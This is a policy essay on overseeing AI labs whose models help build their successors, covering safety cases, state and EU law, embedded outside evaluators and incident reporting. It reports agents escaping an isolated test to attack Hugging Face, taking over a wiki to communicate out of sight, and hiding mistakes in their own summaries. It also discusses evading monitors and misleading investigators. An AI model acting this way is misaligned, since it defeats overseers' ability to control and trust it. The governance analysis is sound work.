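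A safety case written before training concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so developers would have to predict its abilities from earlier models and show that their safeguards would still work if the prediction were somewhat too low. A sensible case would therefore state the conditions under which it holds. These might be that the model's test scores stay within the predicted range and that the monitors catch a given share of staged sabotage attempts. If either condition failed during training, the developer would have to stop and make a new case.

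Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate, since developers may have very different standards. Until then, a company can write and review its own safety argument and approve its own training run.

### Loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is already making companies set out some of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company assesses and reduces the serious risks the Code covers, including loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under California law.

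The document has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

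Self-improvement appears there as one cause of losing control, but no tier depends on the speed of AI research. A laboratory whose models never evade a monitor could double its research pace without reaching a higher tier, and a model that was good at hiding could reach one without speeding up research at all. The *Preparedness Framework* covers research speed, but it is OpenAI's own policy and may go beyond what the law requires.

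The two documents also define severe harm differently. The governance framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if the remaining risk is too high, the governance framework only rules out deployment until OpenAI has reduced it. Only the *Preparedness Framework* calls for halting development.

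For models covered by EU law, OpenAI commits to updating its risk report when it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds. Otherwise, it considers every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. If AI progress ran at twice its normal pace, a year's worth of progress would occur in that interval.

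## Giving outsiders access to the laboratory

Laws that take effect when a laboratory releases a model, like safety cases written just before release, come too late to cover the model's earlier use inside the laboratory. If a laboratory finishes training a model in July and releases it in November, the model could work on its successor for four months before any outsider has a right to test it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law published in June, would require a government evaluation before public release and reports of safety incidents involving "deployed models". These requirements could miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluations triggered by deployment might not show governments how capabilities change over time, so it added periodic assessments that would cover powerful models in internal use.

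### Laws that cover internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most powerful models, including risks from using those models internally. SB 53 also requires developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to Lawfare, both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

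Neither law specifies the safeguards, so each developer chooses them in its own framework. The policy analyst Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that neither law has a mechanism for proactively checking whether developers follow their frameworks.

A developer could therefore comply by promising very little. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, says the company supplemented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz repeats the charge in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic's internal models but lets the company decide its own obligations for them.

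Lehane describes two more California bills, which would regulate assessors. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors. By 9 September, when OpenAI endorsed them, both had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom. As Lehane describes them, neither bill obliges a laboratory to let an assessor in. OpenAI also supports Illinois's SB 315, which it groups with SB 53 and RAISE as evidence of a consensus on the core of frontier safety law. In Massachusetts, it backs independent audits in a bill under consideration.

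The European Commission has stronger powers of inspection than either state. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, request access to the source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. However, the Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission has little power over a model used only inside an American laboratory.

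| Instrument | Who or what it covers | Internal use | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers with $500 million or more in revenue | Covered | No proactive check | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers with $500 million or more in revenue | Covered | No proactive check | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 813 (California) | Organisations that assess AI risks | Depends on the assessment | State designates qualified assessors | Passed by the legislature by September 2026 |
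| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Depends on the audit | Registration and independence rules for auditors | Passed by the legislature by September 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | General-purpose models on the EU market | Limited | Commission can evaluate models and appoint experts | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The starting date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

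### Ball's case for auditors instead of standards

Ball opposes imposing safety and security standards on frontier laboratories now. He doubts that policymakers could design good ones and thinks an attempt would probably make the laboratories' practices worse. He also argues that advanced AI will change what such standards can achieve and what people want from them, so rules written today might soon look misguided. He concludes that the best option is to trust the laboratories with the details, as long as the trust isn't blind.

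His remedy is auditing. If the law required Walmart to publish its accounts but auditors didn't exist, the public couldn't know whether the numbers were right. In practice, private firms check companies' books against accounting rules that a private non-profit writes and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. AI companies must now publish safety policies, but people settle disputes about compliance by arguing online. Ball says this happened in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first release after SB 53's transparency rules took effect.

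Audits are also cheap, costing public companies less than 0.10% of their revenue on average. Ball got this figure by having an AI system analyse regulatory filings and then doing rough checks himself. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay up to $10 million a year, enough for a serious team. A developer that only just met the $500 million condition would pay at most $500,000, enough for two and a half people at $200,000 each.

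*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-authored, also advocates rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices.

The accounting comparison has a weak point, though, because Walmart's auditors check its books against rules that Walmart didn't write, while under SB 53 an AI auditor would check a laboratory against the laboratory's own framework. Such an audit would catch a company that broke its promises but not one that had promised little. Ball expects technologists to lead in writing common standards eventually, which would fix the problem, but waiting for those standards, as he recommends, would mean several years of rather weak audits. These would still be an improvement, since outsiders often can't tell at present whether a company has kept its promises.

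### Evaluators who stay

Automated research can change a great deal within a few weeks, so an auditor who visits once a year could miss major changes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. These evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the process that trains them. They can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether staff do what the company claims (Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The rest of Amodei's plan, which involves limits on the pace of AI progress, depends on this access because nobody could otherwise verify that companies respected the limits.

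Anthropic committed on its own to giving outsiders access and began doing so within five weeks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the basic design of the network).

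According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team of independent evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The team can't pass on what it learns, even to METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish during negotiations, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely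 publication, and openness about limits on access.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will see less. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
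| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic, and the company has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic may give SecureBio broader access and publication rights after the current review.

The restriction on access to architecture details matters more for automated research than for most other risks. If Claude designed a better architecture for its successor, that would be one of the clearest signs that AI was improving AI, but the evaluators would need Anthropic's permission to see the design. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

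METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled came from a separate project, which began well before the embedded programme, according to Sam McCandlish's statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. Anthropic supplied data for it over about eleven weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A permanent team could instead choose which records to examine, which an independent check of Anthropic's 26% figure would require.

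### OpenAI's first assessors

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's essay by calling evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and saying that OpenAI would adopt the approach too. OpenAI had already hosted outside researchers from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside the company to study its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

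OpenAI announced the larger programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training runs for debugging and alignment |
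| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss after the main training run |

Assessors can use unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

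These investigations are useful, and two of Apollo's questions concern models that most laws cover only late. But none of the four assignments involves measuring how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI or how fast the research is moving. An assessor might find that every model behaved well yet learn little about whether people still directed the work.

Several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve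 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

An employee who thinks that colleagues are approving agents' work without reading it is unlikely to say so while the company is listening. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and can use an existing process to get official statements about things they learn informally. It added that nobody has written standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

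Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right. Four months on a specified question can produce better research than an open-ended visit, but it isn't employee-like access, and outsiders won't know what happens after the four months end.

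### A government body to receive the findings

Under these arrangements, each company's evaluators report to that company and to the public. OpenAI's June blueprint would add a government body, CAISI. CAISI would first work with developers, academics, national security agencies and foreign partners to develop methods for measuring progress towards RSI. Frontier developers would then send it their own measurements. Private organisations certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements and examine internal deployments, security and monitoring. They would report their findings to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping up.

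OpenAI also proposed annual audits, in which each large developer would hire an independent firm to check whether it was following its own safety framework and other legal requirements. The technical assessment, which would cover the state of the research, is more valuable for RSI, because a company can comply with every rule while its staff lose track of what the agents are doing.

Congress would have to define RSI more carefully than OpenAI has. In the blueprint, the company described RSI as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and saw early signs of it in existing systems. By September, Lehane was no longer counting such acceleration as RSI. CAISI would measure an acceleration already under way if Congress used the first definition, but under the second it would have to estimate how far off an event was, which is much harder to do and more open to dispute.

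CAISI would also need to grow before it could do any of this. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent and fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries, give it access to classified computers, and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. CAISI would take on new duties in stages as it gained staff. One duty would be to evaluate the most capable models before each public release, by a deadline set in law. If CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

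Suppose the deadline were 30 days, CAISI could evaluate two models at a time, and developers submitted 30 a year. CAISI would finish about 24, and companies could release the other six unevaluated. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving posts at CAISI unfilled. Without a deadline, though, a slow agency could block a model by never finishing its evaluation. The law could protect against both problems by allowing one extension and then, if CAISI still wasn't ready, requiring a private assessor's report before release.

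### Whether anyone could say no

CAISI could recommend mitigations but not block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. One reason for this design is that a new agency with few experts could make serious mistakes. OpenAI also argued that a strong system needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper".

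Public pressure is the main sanction in this design, and it would be weakest for models used inside the laboratory. Customers can refuse to buy a released model with a bad evaluation, but they have no such leverage over a model that the company uses only for its own research. OpenAI's disclosure duty applies to the evaluations before release, while the blueprint sends the technical assessments of RSI and internal deployment to CAISI and does not require anyone to publish them. The government might therefore be the only outsider to know that a laboratory was losing control of its research, and have no power to intervene.

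Amodei had supported transparency laws such as SB 53, but in a June essay he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable since Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including automated research and development, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which has aircraft inspected before they fly.

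In November Amodei extended the idea to the period before release. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or deployed it internally, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei's five principles include embedded evaluators, so every frontier company would have to do what Anthropic does voluntarily.

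Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for these assessments that an unwilling company would find hard to game. An embedded evaluator would help because it is harder for a company to mislead someone who can read the underlying data. But a power to block is useful only if officials will use it on uncertain evidence, and the evidence on research automation is usually uncertain.

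### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The only national commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. President Trump signed it on 29 September with six companies, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

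OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under this accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Anthropic describes the accord as a promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which a company could keep with a few short, narrow reviews. Unless somebody holds OpenAI to Altman's stronger pledge, the accord's promise is likely to become the industry's standard.

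Earlier that month, in a statement on 9 September, OpenAI's Lehane had called for mandatory national requirements for the handful of frontier laboratories and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Until then, OpenAI would support state laws and work with other laboratories on industry standards, starting with monitoring models. Lehane also wanted governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, which went beyond the measuring and advising in the June blueprint, but he didn't name a body that could order a company to stop.

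Amodei was still calling on Congress to legislate on 30 November. One bill, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Another proposal is the Frontier Act. A leaked draft from Anthropic was a variation on it, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, according to Mowshowitz. He thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin also objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block the development or deployment of an AI system.

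Much of the disagreement between the companies is about state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, so that companies face one set of rules. Amodei argues in his November essay that federal law should be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it causes. This is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft unless Anthropic changed its position in between.

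For automated research, a federal minimum has a stronger case than a single national law, because nobody yet knows which rules work and a single law could lock in an early mistake for years. But evaluators can't easily follow five conflicting sets of instructions about the same laboratory. Congress could set common methods for measurement and access while leaving states free to require more safeguards.

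### Money, skills and clearance

Scripps News reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies give it model access and free usage, which it needs for its evaluations and other research. This arrangement removes the simplest conflict of interest but leaves METR dependent on the companies' goodwill, because a company that disliked a report could decline to renew METR's access. Reuters quotes experts who worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

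Ordinary company auditors have the same problem, because the companies they examine pay them. Ball's model relies on public oversight of the auditors to make this tolerable, and AB 1405 would be a step towards that in California. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI certify assessors and give grants to new ones, but developers would still hire their own annual auditors. It would be safer not to let a company choose its auditor, as Bodkin and colleagues prefer. CAISI could collect a fee from each developer and assign assessors itself, and the cost would be trivial at rates close to those Ball gives.

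Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which matter because the companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to a rival.

Few groups can do this work. METR is embedded at Anthropic, took part in OpenAI's summer pilot, and has two of the assignments in OpenAI's November programme. If its methods had a flaw, the public could be misinformed about both companies in the same way. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from METR because METR works with competing companies, so the shortage of evaluators reduces what each of them can see.

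Security clearance is a bigger obstacle to evaluating weapons risks than to measuring automated research. OpenAI points out in its blueprint that only the federal government can combine classified intelligence with expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, so a private evaluator may be unable to judge how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Little of the knowledge needed to measure automated research is classified, but it is held by the laboratories and a few outside groups, so the government would have to recruit people who have it. CAISI could start this work with a few good hires, well before it had the classified computers that OpenAI wants for it.

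### After a bad finding

METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI is an early example of what happens when embedded evaluators find a problem. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI later told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

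The evaluators did their job, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI's account of the outcome. The obvious improvement is a follow-up visit on a fixed date. This would take little work, since the evaluators already know the system and would only have to test whether the earlier attacks still work.

Anthropic's terms are better, but they don't settle what happens if the company disagrees. If METR's team found that people no longer read most of the AI-written code that goes into training runs, it could tell Anthropic's staff the same day and publish the finding later. If Anthropic redacted the details, METR could object in public. But if Anthropic considered the risk acceptable and carried on, METR could not stop the next run. California might have a case if Anthropic had broken its published framework, but a framework that contains little about internal deployment would be hard to break.

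Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but a bank supervisor works for an authority that can restrict what the bank does, and METR is not backed by such an authority. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

The courts offer another remedy. In the week OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit comes after the event and may take years, and in that time a model in internal use could help produce several successors. METR could also withdraw its six people from Anthropic and explain why. Investors and lawmakers would probably pay attention, but the laboratory would lose its best-informed outside observers.

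## Reporting incidents

Few laboratories have outside evaluators working in them, so most people learn of a failure from a company announcement, an independent researcher or the victim. A reporting scheme should make this less haphazard. Its designers have to decide what counts as an incident, how to grade severity, how soon a developer must report, who receives the report, who investigates, and what everyone else is told.

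*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority, while sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Developers can stop sharing at any time but can't opt out of reporting that the law requires.

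### What counts as an incident

In an ordinary cyber incident, someone compromises a computer system or its data. An AI agent, however, can cause harm with a system it has permission to use. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit this case, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or measures for human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control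 incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies treat an action as instructed, and so exclude it, if an attacker directed it, for example by planting commands in a web page that the agent reads. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for studying what models do unprompted, but the victim suffers the same harm whether or not an attacker was involved, and finding out may take weeks. A duty to report should therefore apply before anyone has established the cause.

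The agencies left a common severity scale to future work. For now, they ask each organisation to set its own scores, so one laboratory could rate an incident as minor when another would rate it as an emergency. OpenAI wants common levels across countries.

Many of the incidents that matter most for automated research happen during training and testing, so a severity scale based only on harm to outsiders would underrate them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that on 9 July, OpenAI discovered that several instances of a model in its GPT-5.6 series had inserted instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. Models write these summaries during long tasks and then continue working from them. A researcher who relied on one might accept a false result. If the concealment earned the model a higher score in training, the model would learn to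 conceal more. Severity should therefore also depend on whether an agent defeated a control and whether its work could have influenced a later model.

### The Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test that should have been isolated. METR's investigation, also published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

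OpenAI does not consider the attack a direct result of RSI. That is reasonable, since the agents were taking a test rather than building a successor. But laboratories also rely on isolated environments when agents do research, and agents that can escape from a test environment might escape from those too.

California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The attack was nonetheless one of the reasons the state sued OpenAI in November.

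OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Reports under these rules go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Scheme | Does the attack qualify? | Who would receive a report | Who would investigate |
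|---|---|---|---|
| California's reporting law | No, according to state officials | No report required | No investigation required |
| EU rules | OpenAI notified the authorities | AI Office and national authorities | No independent investigation required |
| OpenAI's framework (September 2026, voluntary) | Yes, as a large investigation | The public, if OpenAI decides to publish | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams |
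| Federal practices (October 2026, voluntary) | Yes, by the definition of a control incident | Affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | The developer |

A less dramatic case is harder to classify. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to communicate. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it before Reuters reported it in September. The company said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web says the episode doesn't fit cleanly into the European categories. It would probably be a control incident under the American definition, because the agencies give unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example.

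### OpenAI's reporting framework

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI promised to set standards for disclosing such cases, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports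 on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

OpenAI could therefore take longest to publish the most serious incidents. A full investigation may well need months, especially when it involves another company. But OpenAI could set a short deadline for a preliminary notice giving the date, the model and the parties affected, and publish the causes later.

Even so, the deadlines for simpler cases would be a large improvement if OpenAI keeps to them. It discovered the most recent of its six cases on 9 August, 38 days before publication. It took 69 days to publish the case of summaries that hid mistakes, and 114 days to publish cases from 25 May. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to publish several cases together.

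OpenAI can now publish incidents before fixing the behaviour. It also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until those criteria exist, OpenAI's staff rely on their own judgment to decide whether to publish.

### When the clock starts

On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days and notified the department in early October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the episode to show that reporting time can be measured from different starting points. Anthropic notified the police fairly soon after it detected the tip, but the police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

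If the legal reporting period starts when a developer detects an incident, developers with poor monitoring get more time. If it starts when the incident occurs, a developer could miss the deadline before knowing that anything had happened. A practical rule would start the period at detection but make developers report the dates of both the incident and its detection, so that regulators could see which developers were slow to notice.

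The security company Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents and found a median of 70 days between an AI agent's first harmful action and disclosure (IT Brew, *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Without the version, another laboratory or an evaluator can't tell whether a later model still has the problem.

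If a model misbehaved on its first day and nobody noticed for 72 days, it could already have spent eight weeks working on its successors, even with Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models.

### The federal government's demand

Another of Anthropic's October disclosures led the White House to get involved. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

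President Trump had just set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his administration's term for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force declared that companies had a national security obligation to disclose incidents and repair the harm (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It also warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs (RMF24, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*), but the force named no penalty or means of enforcement.

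A week later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The demand therefore seems closer to political pressure than to a rule. A company that relies on the government's goodwill may well comply, but it can't look up which incidents count or how many days it has to report them. Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, is designing the reporting process. The force has 120 days from its creation, until about the start of February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations.

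The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in the same month are much more specific, but voluntary. Under these practices, as described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any legal duty to notify CISA and voluntarily tell the NSA and NIST's AI centre (CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI) about control incidents and near-misses. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

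After an incident, developers should preserve the model's weights (its internal parameters) and a copy of the environment it was working in, as far as an investigation needs them. This matters for automated research because a laboratory may replace a model within weeks, and nobody can rerun the model to test an explanation without its weights. The agencies also want developers to check that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. A company that followed this advice would have to pause the affected work after any serious incident.

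### GovAI's proposals

GovAI proposes that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had given them access voluntarily. GovAI says the limited scope of such investigations left important questions unanswered.

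It also recommends more reliable attribution, so that a victim can find out whose agents attacked it, and a list of the data that developers must preserve. Both would give investigators better evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states had to demand that evidence be kept, which a standing rule would have made unnecessary.

Investigators also need evidence the agent could not have altered. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable method to prevent this. For example, investigators shouldn't take the summaries edited by OpenAI's models at face value. Logs from the system the agent acted on are more reliable, provided the agent couldn't write to them.

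The most contentious proposal, from GovAI, is to test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. Matias and Zhang say that New York's RAISE Act gives some developers an incentive not to report. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape liability for recklessness by reporting it promptly. A narrower version would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but still let victims sue over the harm.

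GovAI would also require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, have someone check that they fixed it, and share the lessons across the industry. OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood lacked such a check.

### Counts and rates

Suppose a laboratory records 20 incidents in 1 million agent-hours one year and 40 in 4 million the next. The rate has halved, from 20 per million agent-hours to 10. A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had doubled while the laboratory truthfully reported that its agents had become twice as reliable.

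Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms can't be interpreted without the number of opportunities for harm. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars because companies record both crashes and miles. In medicine, they could divide the same number of harms by the number of model outputs, AI-assisted decisions or patient visits, and get a different rate each time. OpenAI likewise warned that its six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

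Agent-hours are the best basic denominator for incident rates in automated research, because a laboratory can take them from its computing logs and use them to compare different kinds of work. If Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would accumulate a million hours in about a day and a half. At 10 incidents per million hours, there would be about seven a day. The rate would help show whether controls were improving, but the number of incidents would still determine how many investigators the company needed and how many chances there were for something to go badly wrong.

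A laboratory should report agent-hours and incidents separately for each level of permission, because an hour spent summarising papers carries less risk than an hour with permission to start a training run. An agent that works twice as fast has twice as many chances to misbehave in an hour, so for the most serious incidents the laboratory should also report the rate per thousand high-stakes actions, such as changing production code or launching a training run.

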